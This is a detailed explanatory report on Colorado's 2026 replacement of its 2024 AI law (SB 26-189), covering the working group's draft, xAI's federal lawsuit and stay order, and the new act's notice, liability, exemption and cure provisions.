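Every voting member did support sending the draft forward, but nearly all voted for it with "targeted revisions", meaning they wanted amendments. Burrows said he was one of the few who accepted the text as it stood. The Colorado Technology Association said its yes vote depended on changes. Titone, who had not been in the room, had heard of "a lot of yes with caveats".

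The governor's office acknowledged some of this in its announcement, which referred to "refinements to be addressed during the legislative process", according to MeriTalk. But most headlines and summaries used the word "unanimous" without mentioning the refinements.

The caveats mattered because the members did not all want the same revisions. Coltrain and Klamann noted that a change to satisfy one member might anger another, and nobody had worked out how to resolve such conflicts. A member that voted yes in March could therefore oppose the bill in May without contradicting itself if it had not won its amendment. Furman said on the day of the announcement that the draft "isn't a completely finished product" and that revisions were still arriving. Her Chamber's position on the resulting bill was still "amend" in early May, The Denver Gazette reported, though she spoke in favor of the bill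 at the first hearing.

Even so, the group had gotten much further than the earlier task force. Its draft included statutory language on several questions the task force had left open, including the right to cure and the right to appeal, and proposed a start date of January 1, 2027. Some provisions left decisions to others. For instance, the attorney general would write rules by the end of 2026 detailing what a rejected applicant would learn.

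### The argument over closed doors

The earlier task force had worked publicly, and the Colorado General Assembly posted its presentations, meeting summaries, handouts and draft recommendations online. The working group's meetings were not fully open to the public, and Coltrain and Klamann called it "a small, cloistered group" by design. When the bill reached its first hearing, Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that critics saw the bill's closed-door origins as a warning sign.

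With lobbyists kept out and no running commentary in the press, members of the working group could try out a concession without having to defend it the next morning. Defenders of this method could point to August 2025, when lobbying destroyed a deal within half a day of its announcement, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), a reprinted Denver Post story.

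Lawmakers and interest groups also negotiated the August deal largely in private, over a few days, and it fell apart because much of the technology industry had never agreed to it. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence that secrecy helped the working group. The public task force is a better test of open negotiation. It failed to agree on the hard questions, but it met only six times. The working group had a facilitator, fewer members, a year of rejected drafts to learn from and a deadline that frightened business. Members told lawmakers that they had met for six months and gone through 11 drafts. Privacy probably helped, especially on liability, but any of these other differences might have been enough to produce a deal.

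Critics also had reason to object to the group's membership, because Polis chose the participants and had supported a federal ban on state AI rules. But he also appointed people with a record of disagreeing with him. The ACLU had backed the August bill that the technology industry rejected, and the ACLU's representative voted for the March draft.

The group's secrecy was a problem however good its members were. For example, the draft widened the exemption for health care, and its terms were more favorable to hospitals, which had a representative in the group, than to insurers. The public could not see who had asked for that or what they had offered in exchange. In an open committee, a patients' group could have challenged the change while members were still debating it.

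The deal also constrained lawmakers, because changing the bill might make the agreement collapse. By May, members of the group were pleading with them to leave it alone. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but told the House he found it "incredibly alarming" that six months of work had produced something so weak. He wanted consumers to be able to sue, but the draft had ruled that out before any legislator could vote on it.

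### A draft with no route through the Capitol

On March 24, a week after the announcement, sixteen labor and civic organizations launched the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, or PART. Its members included the AFL-CIO, AARP Colorado, the Colorado Education Association, a Teamsters local and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The ACLU and the Community Economic Defense Project, which both had people in the working group, were also members, so they now had a public campaign too. Towards Justice's launch statement, *New Organization Will Protect Everyday Coloradans from Tech Overreach* (2026), quoted both Robinson and Molina.

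The statement was much angrier than the draft's reception had been. It accused large technology companies of buying politicians and dodging the courts, and cited a Consumer Reports poll in which 72% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in job screening and interviews. It neither endorsed nor attacked the draft. PART wanted people to know when AI affected important decisions, to be able to challenge the results, and to have recourse when companies caused harm. The draft partly met the first two aims but offered much less recourse than the groups had sought in August. PART said it would work to bring the legislation into line with its aims, and by the time the bill appeared, the coalition was "cautiously optimistic".

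Members of the working group told Coltrain and Klamann that they had no process for guiding their draft through the legislature, though Furman and others hoped to stay united as lawmakers and outside interests proposed changes. Robinson said the way forward was "clear as mud". Titone doubted that a bill along these lines could pass without significant changes.

The draft also had no sponsor, and much depended on Rodriguez. As majority leader, he had tightly controlled earlier AI bills, arranging committees to get the votes he wanted and killing his own bill in 2025 when others seemed likely to change it. His first response to the draft was guarded. According to Colorado Public Radio's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), he said he wanted the law to have teeth, and that his priorities were telling consumers about the decision and giving them a chance to correct it.

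A day later, Rodriguez was more supportive. He told Axios, in *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026), that parts of the draft needed adjusting, but that the group had kept the important provisions on transparency and discrimination, and that he was willing to sponsor it. The session had eight weeks left, and he introduced the bill more than six weeks later.

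## What did the xAI lawsuit and the court's stay do?

On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing the 2024 AI law or any replacement that lawmakers enacted that session. Weiser had requested the order jointly with the two parties suing him, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department. The order also covers SB 26-189, which Rodriguez introduced four days later. As of mid-November, the court had not ruled on any of the arguments against the old law.

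### Trump's executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, two months into the working group's talks. He wanted a single "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of state AI laws, and Colorado was the only state he named. He wrote that its law could push AI models to give false answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

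Trump left out the limiting word "unlawful" when he quoted the statute. He was addressing a real dispute, since an accurate prediction can still affect groups unequally, and a company afraid of liability might make its system less accurate to even out the results. But SB 24-205 did not require false output.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The U.S. attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline and still had not released the list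 at the end of April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

Colorado's officials were lukewarm about the law. KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) reported that shortly before Trump signed the order, Weiser wrote to congressional leaders that he was dismayed by the threat to the state's funding, but he also faulted the law. Polis still favored a national framework and said he was encouraged that Colorado could get its own law right in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). Lawmakers of both parties told Westword that they would keep regulating AI.

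### xAI's complaint

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026, less than three months before companies had to comply with the 2024 law. It asked the court to declare SB 24-205 unconstitutional and to stop him from enforcing it against xAI.

xAI first had to show that the law applied to it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company said that personnel departments can use its AI model, Grok, to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. It argued that these uses made Grok a high-risk system and xAI a developer, subject to a possible penalty of $20,000 for each violation.

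xAI argued mainly that the law violated its right to free speech. Developers choose a model's training data, the examples used to refine it, its standing instructions and the filters on its output. xAI called these choices editorial judgments protected by the First Amendment. It argued that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force the company to change what Grok says and to promote Colorado's views, particularly on racial justice. It also objected to the law's disclosure requirements.

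The examples in the complaint fit this argument badly. They included Google's Gemini drawing popes and Vikings in a range of ethnicities, how chatbots answer questions about gun control, and whether they advise walking or driving to a gas station 100 feet away. The 2024 law's duty of care applied only to systems that contributed to decisions about somebody's job, loan or home, and none of these examples involves such a decision. If the Denver retailer used Grok to rank applicants, xAI would have to argue that the ranking, or the work of designing the system behind it, was protected speech, which is harder than making that argument about political opinions.

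xAI's second argument was that Colorado was regulating business in other states. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting how much a state may burden interstate trade, even where Congress has not acted. xAI is based in California and has no offices in Colorado, and it complained that the law applied wherever an AI system affected a single Colorado resident. But the company also told the court that it did business in Colorado and had many registered users there, which was why the law covered it.

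xAI also argued that the law was too vague to satisfy due process, because a company could not tell what it prohibited. The complaint listed "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" as badly defined terms. The statute defined the first two at length, so the third is the better example. The complaint added that lawmakers had left the attorney general to settle the meaning through rules. He had not written any yet, so a judge would have had to assess the vagueness of a law that was still incomplete.

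xAI's last argument was that the exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination violated equal protection. xAI said the exception permitted the kind of discrimination that Colorado favored.

Polis and Weiser's own criticism of the law helped xAI make its case. The complaint quoted the governor's "reservations" from 2024, both open letters asking for changes or delay, and Weiser's remark in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic".

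xAI has not done well with similar suits elsewhere. In March 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, because the company had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In September it lost a bid to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which concerns sexualized images, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) announced. Those laws differ a good deal from Colorado's, and neither case says much about the diversity exception.

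### The Justice Department joins

The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. This was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It is unclear whether the new litigation task force was behind the motion. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's press statement did not mention the task force.

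Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department join the lawsuit the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to join an equal-protection lawsuit once the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance, so his decision did not indicate what he thought of the department's arguments.

In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection arguments, objecting to the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact and to the diversity exception. It did not take up xAI's other arguments.

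Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. Suppose the retailer's program ranks women lower than men on average. The department argued that a company responsible for preventing that risk would have to consider sex when building or adjusting the program, and so would have to discriminate to comply. Colorado could reply that the law covered only "unlawful" impact, which other statutes already prohibited. The department had already answered that companies had to act on a mere risk, before any court had found a disparity unlawful, so they would adjust for every disparity they saw. "Demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," it wrote, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. This is a serious point about incentives, though the law required reasonable care, not equal results.

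The department argued that the diversity exception would make the same conduct legal when it favored some groups and illegal when it favored others. According to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, the department relied on Supreme Court decisions that require a government to have specific evidence of past discrimination before it tries to remedy it by race, and said no such evidence existed in so new an industry. The exception was narrower than either plaintiff's summary suggested. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. The retailer could have used AI to advertise a job more widely, but the exception did not cover using it to choose among applicants.

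Colorado never answered any of this in court. Weiser's reply was due on June 12, but the April order suspended that deadline. Mekelburg (2026) reported in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* that his office declined to comment on the day the Justice Department joined the suit. Rodriguez, who was not a party, gave the clearest defense, saying that the suit had no merit and that courts would uphold the states' right to protect their residents from AI.

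### What the court ordered

On April 24 xAI and Weiser filed a joint motion to suspend the case, followed the same day by a revised version that included the Justice Department. In the motion, Weiser said he did not intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the rules were finished. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes both statements.

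Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, who handles preliminary matters in the case, granted the revised motion on April 27. He wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's brief *Minute Order* (2026) that a pause would save the parties money, use the court's time well and not harm people outside the case. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology disagreed about the harm, telling StateScoop that delay would leave Coloradans exposed to "real and documented harms" from AI decisions.

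The order has four numbered clauses.

**Clause 1** bars the attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, an order blocking a law while a lawsuit continues. It applies to violations of the 2024 law or of a replacement "enacted during this legislative session". xAI had not yet requested an injunction. Because the protection depends on when the violation happened, on a plain reading the attorney general cannot wait for the period to end and then punish a company for what it did during that time.

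As Chung worded it, the clause protects every developer and deployer. Cooper and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as Weiser's agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The clause restrains only the attorney general, and only under these two laws, so a rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law.

Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, the day after the legislative session ended. Reading the phrase about the session so literally that it excludes the bill would defeat the purpose of the motion, which the parties filed because they expected a replacement. Weiser's own commitment covered any replacement and set no deadline for enacting it.

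Clause 2 requires xAI to file its injunction motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days of the "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 law or its replacement. Several reports, including those by HR Dive and Bloomberg Law, wrongly said that new legislation alone would also start the 28 days. Under that reading, the deadline would have been June 11, four weeks after Polis signed the bill, but the docket shows no motion then or in the following five months.

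Clause 3 cancels the June 16 scheduling conference and suspends every other deadline until the court rules on the injunction. Clause 4 disposes of the original joint motion, which the revised one had made moot.

The 14 days begin only when the court rules on xAI's motion, so the order is not a 14-day stay. Nor is it a temporary restraining order, which a judge grants to one side in an emergency after considering, among other things, how strong its case looks. Proskauer (2026), a law firm, called it an "injunction", which is closer, since Chung did restrict what Weiser could do, though with Weiser's agreement. On April 24, Domenico granted only the Justice Department's request to join the lawsuit and passed the other motion to Chung, so Cole is wrong to credit Domenico with granting the pause that day.

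Proskauer also told employers that, given the order and the pending bill, the 2024 law would not take effect on June 30. The order alone did not change that date. If the legislature had failed again, companies would have had to comply from June 30 with a law the attorney general could not enforce.

### Duties without enforcement

Something similar is likely to happen with SB 26-189. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, and Chung's order does not postpone them. But the ban on enforcement will end only after several other steps, most of which have no fixed date.

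The attorney general must first adopt final rules, which the 2026 law requires by the end of 2026. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published a draft in August, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing was scheduled for October 26. If he adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28, 2027 to file its motion. Both sides will want time to argue it, and the order sets no deadline for the judge to rule. If the ruling came on March 31, the protected period would run through April 14.

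Suppose that in February the Denver retailer turns down an applicant and never tells her that a program ranked her. The retailer has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot investigate in February or, if the order stands as written, in May. The court would have to rule by December 17, 2026, for the attorney general to be able to enforce the law against violations on January 1. As of November 16, when the Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket, xAI had not filed its motion or an amended complaint. The only new entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

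The order has no provision for xAI missing its deadline or losing interest. Without a motion there would be no ruling, so the 14 days would never begin. The attorney general would presumably have to ask the court to lift the ban.

xAI's rivals could also lose protection if it wins. The order covers all companies, but the complaint asks the court to stop enforcement only against xAI. If the judge granted exactly that, every other company would become subject to enforcement for violations after the 14 days, just as it would if xAI lost.

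### Did the suit shape the bill?

The working group published its draft on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. As Cole notes, the draft had already dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, most of the developers' disclosures and the diversity exception, so the lawsuit cannot explain their removal.

The bill did not get weaker after the suit. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, found SB 26-189 virtually identical to the March draft except for a tighter limit on the right to cure, which went against the industry.

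The suit may have affected the timing, but it is hard to say whether it sped up or delayed the bill. The stay made the June 30 deadline much less frightening, which could have led businesses to abandon the deal. But the stay protected them equally under a new law, so they gained nothing from blocking one, and xAI's challenge gave the state another reason to replace the provisions under attack. Titone predicted after the order that lawmakers would pass a rewrite before June 30, and told Bloomberg Law that it was normal for a subject like this to wait until the end of the session.

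Rodriguez gave two accounts of federal influence on the bill within a few days. When he introduced it, he said he had not structured it to meet federal concerns, according to The Sum & Substance's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* (2026). At its first hearing on May 5, he told senators he was unhappy that it was less comprehensive, and presented it as a response to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". He also blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on the issue.

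The two statements can both be true, since Rodriguez may have accepted a narrower bill because he thought a stronger one could not survive in 2026, without writing any clause to satisfy the Justice Department. He said he had originally wanted developers to test their systems for discrimination, a requirement that the administration and much of the industry opposed. He may also have made his remarks at the hearing to excuse a compromise that disappointed his allies.

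If federal pressure did influence the text, it more likely came from the December executive order than from the lawsuit, because the order was issued while the working group was still negotiating. The pressure continued after Colorado replaced the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026, two months after Polis signed SB 26-189, a new Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

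## What does SB 26-189 require, and what did it drop?

From January 1, 2027, SB 26-189 requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, and to explain the software's role if the decision goes against them. It drops the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk programs, impact assessments and discrimination reports. The new law does not require companies to test their software for bias, although older laws still forbid them to discriminate.

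Most of the act's wording comes from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's March draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), which was already a complete bill. The table compares that draft with the 2024 law and the signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | March 2026 draft | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
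|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI systems, meaning those that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal information and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person | Same as the draft |
| Trigger | The system makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one | The output "materially influences" a consequential decision | Same as the draft |
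| Developer duties | Reasonable care; documents on uses, data, limits and bias testing; a website statement; reports of discrimination risks | Documents on uses, training data, limits and human review; notice of material updates; records for three years | Same, but public release notes can serve as update notices if the developer alerts each deployer |
| Deployer duties | Reasonable care; a risk program; yearly impact assessments; a website statement; notices; reports of discrimination | Notice of use; an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome; records for three years | Same, but the notice must come before the use |
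| Consumer rights | Principal reasons for the decision; data correction; an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | The software's role in the decision; data correction; a right to request human review, to the extent commercially reasonable | Same, but the deployer must provide the review, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Liability for discrimination | No rule of its own | Developer and deployer each answer for their share of fault; some indemnity clauses are void | Same as the draft |
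| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Right to cure | None, but a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations | 90 days, with no expiry date | 60 days, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; ends January 1, 2030 |
| Exemptions | Small deployers, from some duties; insurers and banks under comparable rules; some health care uses; some federally approved systems | Insurers under state algorithm rules; most health care uses; drug research | Similar, plus medical devices under federal oversight; health providers outside Colorado lose the exemption |
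| Start date | February 1, 2026, later moved to June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

### Which software the act covers

The 2026 law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which does not have to be artificial intelligence, the subject of the 2024 law. A tenant-screening program that adds up points by a fixed formula could qualify, because it processes personal data and produces a score that helps a landlord decide. The act excludes calculators, databases, spell-checkers and similar tools, as well as ordinary spreadsheets that a person has to analyze.

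The 2024 law protected only Colorado residents. The 2026 law covers anyone a company is evaluating for access to an opportunity in Colorado, including someone in Wyoming who applies to rent an apartment in Denver.

Most of the act's duties apply only to "covered" automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that materially influences a consequential decision. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision ("non-de minimis" in the statute) and must affect the outcome. The act's examples include ranking, scoring or recommending people, and constraining the choice. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

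Suppose the Denver retailer's program ranks 400 job applicants, and managers interview the top 20. The definition covers the program because its ranking determines who gets an interview, even though a manager makes the final choice.

SB 26-189 excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize, translate or present information for human review. For example, it doesn't cover a tool that translates résumés and puts them into a standard layout, provided a recruiter then reads them all. The act would cover the same tool if it began labeling applicants "strong" or "weak" and the recruiter relied on the labels.

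A harder case is a manager who receives the scores but insists that she ignored them and read every application. The 2024 law would have covered the program because an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. The 2026 law requires the output to affect the outcome, and the retailer could argue that the scores did not. The applicant would have trouble disputing that, because a retailer that thinks the law doesn't cover its program will not tell her about it. The attorney general could answer that the act lists scoring as one way of affecting a decision. He may write rules on the definition, including presumptions and examples.

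The act does not cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. If a retailer's manager pasted résumés into such a chatbot and asked for the best five, the act would probably still cover the retailer, because she intended the chatbot to help her decide. The chatbot's developer would not have to give the retailer any documents, because that duty applies only to uses for which the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system.

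### What a rejected applicant gets

Suppose that in February 2027 the program ranks an applicant 212th out of 400, and the retailer rejects her.

Before using the program on her application, the retailer must give her a clear and conspicuous notice that it will do so and tell her how to get more information. A prominent link beside the online application form is enough. Unlike the 2024 law, SB 26-189 does not require the notice to describe the program.

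Within 30 days of the decision, the retailer must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to request more details. If she asks, the retailer must tell her the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, but only to the extent that the developer supplied the necessary information. The retailer can withhold trade secrets but must tell her when it does.

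The act does not require the retailer to say why it rejected her. Unless the attorney general's rules require more, the retailer could probably comply by writing that a program ranked all the applicants and that managers interviewed only the top 20, without explaining why she came 212th. The 2024 law would have entitled her to the principal reasons for the decision.

She can also ask to have wrong personal data corrected, for example if the program read her three years of retail experience as three months. But she cannot demand a better score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The act also doesn't expressly require the retailer to rerun the ranking with the right figure, so the correction may do little for her unless someone reconsiders the decision.

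The act provides for "meaningful human review" of decisions. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to overturn the decision. They must look at the available primary evidence, such as the applicant's application, and not simply default to the program's output. They must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output.

The 2024 law had no such definition, so a reviewer might have complied by glancing at the ranking and confirming it. But the new act guarantees review to fewer people, because it replaces the 2024 law's test of technical feasibility with the draft's test of commercial reasonableness. The act does not define commercial reasonableness, so the retailer could decline to review all 380 applicants who never got an interview.

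If the retailer ignores these duties, the applicant cannot sue under the act. She can complain to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the act would require less than half a full-time position.

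Under the 2024 law, the retailer would have had to use reasonable care, run a risk program and complete yearly impact assessments, starting long before she applied. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the reasons, a chance to correct her data and an appeal. It would also have had to report any discrimination it discovered.

The 2024 law would have exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from some duties if they met its other conditions. The 2026 law removes those duties for all firms and has no small-business exemption, so a firm with ten employees owes applicants the same notices as a national chain. The 2024 law would also have required small firms to give notices.

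### Who pays when the software discriminates

SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer of covered ADMT according to how much each contributed to a violation. This rule applies to lawsuits under state anti-discrimination laws, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, when the ADMT materially influenced the decision at issue. SB 26-189 does not itself define or prohibit discrimination.

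Suppose the applicant sues both companies and wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 30% at fault, because it trained the program on biased hiring records, and the retailer 70% at fault, because it ignored signs of the bias. Under the 2026 law, the developer owes her $30,000 and the retailer owes her $70,000. If the retailer is bankrupt and has no insurance, she gets only the developer's $30,000.

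Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $100,000 from the developer, which would cover the bankrupt retailer's $70,000 share. If both companies can pay, she receives $100,000 under either rule.

The act also limits a developer's liability to cases where the retailer used the program in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If the developer sold the program for planning shifts and the retailer used it to choose whom to hire, the developer would normally not be liable under this rule, but the retailer would still be liable for its own conduct.

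The fault provision covers only claims under state law, so it does not govern suits under federal civil-rights statutes. It also leaves joint and several liability in place wherever existing law permits it.

It is less clear whether the act makes developers easier to sue, and a court will probably have to decide. The March draft provided that a developer could be liable "for a violation of existing law" in a discrimination case. The signed act's opening sentence omits those words and provides only that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in such a case. An applicant could argue that this exposes developers directly, even if they are not her employer. A developer could reply that the act creates no new private right of action and still refers elsewhere to violations of existing law, so a developer is liable only if the older statute already applies to it.

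The 2024 law, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, had no rule on joint and several liability and left existing remedies alone. The rule came from Rodriguez's unsuccessful rewrite of August 2025. Some summaries misdescribe the change. For example, a comparison chart in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the rule as part of the original law.

### The ban on some indemnity clauses

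Companies often shift liability through indemnity clauses, contract terms in which one company promises to cover another's losses. A large developer might require every customer to cover any damages for discrimination, and the retailer would then pay the developer's $30,000 as well as its own $70,000.

SB 26-189 voids contract clauses that would make a developer or an employer pay for the other's acts or omissions when they violate Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The ban protects developers as well as employers, since a powerful employer cannot force a small software firm to cover the employer's share of the liability.

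The one exception is that a developer can still enforce an indemnity clause if the retailer used the program in a way the developer had not intended or agreed to, provided the developer gave the retailer the documents the act requires. Developers therefore have a good reason to state precisely what their products are for.

Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI contracts immediately. Other contract terms remain enforceable, and a developer and its customer can both buy insurance. The developer can build the cost of its insurance into its prices, so small customers may still bear part of its risk.

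### Who is exempt

The largest exemption, for health care, frees organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, from nearly all the act's duties except in employment decisions. A Denver hospital that uses a program to decide which patients see a specialist first owes them only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. If it uses a program to decide who qualifies for discounted care, it must explain the program's role, how to correct data and, where applicable, how to request a review. A nurse the hospital rejects for a job has the same rights as the retailer's applicant.

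A health care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company that treats Colorado patients entirely from Texas must comply with the whole act. The Colorado Hospital Association told Colorado Politics that it supported more safeguards for patients when no Colorado-based provider oversees the AI tools.

As under the 2024 law, insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination count as compliant in their insurance business. They must still follow the new act when they hire. The act also keeps the draft's accommodation for schools.

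SB 26-189 dropped the 2024 law's exemption for banks subject to comparable rules, but lenders can combine the act's notices with their federal credit notices. The act also doesn't count fraud prevention as a consequential decision, which removes bankers' earlier worry about blocked card payments.

EPIC objects that SB 26-189 exempts many of the industries likely to use this technology. That criticism is fair for the health care and insurance provisions, but the law still covers employers, landlords and lenders, who make many of the decisions that prompted the 2024 law.

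### The right to cure

SB 26-189 reduces the March draft's 90-day cure period to 60 days. It also ends the right to cure on January 1, 2030, while the draft set no expiry date.

Under both texts, the attorney general can skip the cure period if he can show that a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The signed act also requires him to send a notice only if he considers a cure possible. A violation may be impossible to cure if, for example, the retailer used the program without first telling the applicant about it, since it cannot go back and warn her. The attorney general might accept a promise to notify future applicants, but the act leaves that judgment to him.

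If the attorney general discovers a violation after an enforcement case has begun, the company cannot end the case by fixing the problem within 60 days of written notice, but the court can take the fix into account when it sets the penalty.

The signed act is less strict than the draft toward companies that fix their violations. Under the draft, the attorney general could still seek a court order against such a company, and the company had to describe its fix in writing. The signed act has neither provision. It allows the attorney general to sue if a company "fails to cure" a violation within 60 days, which suggests that he cannot sue a company that fixes the violation in that time.

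The act also requires him to report to lawmakers every January, beginning in 2028, on the cases he filed and the cure periods he offered. The subsection containing this requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so he will owe only two reports.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the expiry of a company's right to fix a violation depends on the date of the lawsuit, not the date of the violation. On that reading, a company that broke the law in December 2029 could face a lawsuit in January 2030 without a chance to fix the problem. In practice, the right will matter for less than three years, because the attorney general cannot enforce the act while the order in the xAI case lasts.

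### Was the bill "98%" the group's draft?

Rodriguez said the bill was "98%" based on the working group's proposal, with revisions to make it easier to understand, according to The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). He said he had requested only one change, the three-year limit on the right to cure.

The working group's draft includes the right to cure in its enforcement section, although the Gazette reported that the group had left it out. The Sum & Substance correctly reported that the right came from the group and that Rodriguez added the expiry date.

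The 98% figure is fair as a rough estimate. The bill took its definitions, notices, fault rule, indemnity ban and start date from the draft, often word for word. But it made more changes than Rodriguez's account suggests, and more than the one exception Woodruff found when he called the two texts virtually identical. The version Rodriguez introduced on May 1, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), already contained all of the following changes.

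Some of the changes help consumers. The draft provided that a rejected applicant "may request" human review but did not expressly require the deployer to agree. The bill added that the deployer "shall provide" an opportunity for review, though still only to the extent commercially reasonable. It required the attorney general to write rules on correction and review, which the draft had left optional. It also set aside several exceptions in Colorado's privacy law that could have blocked requests to correct data.

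Other changes help companies. The draft required a deployer to disclose what the developer had provided, as well as what the deployer itself reasonably knew about the software and its data. The bill limited this to information from the developer. It also exempted medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, whereas the draft had exempted only drug makers' research.

One change, to the rules on facial recognition, may be an accident. The draft exempted fraud prevention from the law, but the exemption included facial recognition only if its sole purpose was to confirm that someone was who they claimed to be. The bill split this clause into three and kept the limit on facial recognition only in the part about economic sanctions. The draft would probably have applied to a bank comparing loan applicants' faces with a gallery of suspected fraudsters, but the act appears to exempt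 this use.

The draft's health care exemption excused hospitals from the entire law outside employment, including the rules on fault and indemnity. Under the bill, those two rules apply to hospitals, so a software company cannot make a hospital pay for the company's own discrimination. The bill also requires providers to operate from within Colorado to qualify for the exemption.

None of this changes the basic compromise, and the right to cure is still the clearest departure from the group's draft. Before passing the bill, lawmakers moved it slightly closer to that draft by restoring the phrase "existing law" throughout the liability section, where the introduced version had said "other law."

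### When the old law ends

SB 26-189 has a confusing effective-date clause. The bill as introduced had no such clause, only a "safety clause", which in Colorado lets a bill take effect as soon as the governor signs it. Under that version, the 2024 law would have ended in May 2026, before companies had to comply with it.

On May 5 a Senate committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), which postponed the act's effective date to January 1, 2027, except for a few provisions. This gave companies time to prepare, but it also postponed the section that repeals the 2024 law. Read literally, the amendment left the old law in place and required companies to comply with it from June 30 through December 31, 2026. A later amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), clarified that the new law applies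 to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, but did not mention the old law.

Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) says the 2024 law will not take effect, and other law firms agree. Neither the act nor the legislature's summary addresses the gap. The gap has mattered little in practice because the order in the xAI case bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law against violations in those months, and that law never let individuals sue.

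The legislature's web page gives the act's effective date as May 14, 2026. That is correct only for the provisions that took effect when Polis signed it, including the attorney general's duty to write rules and the money for his department.

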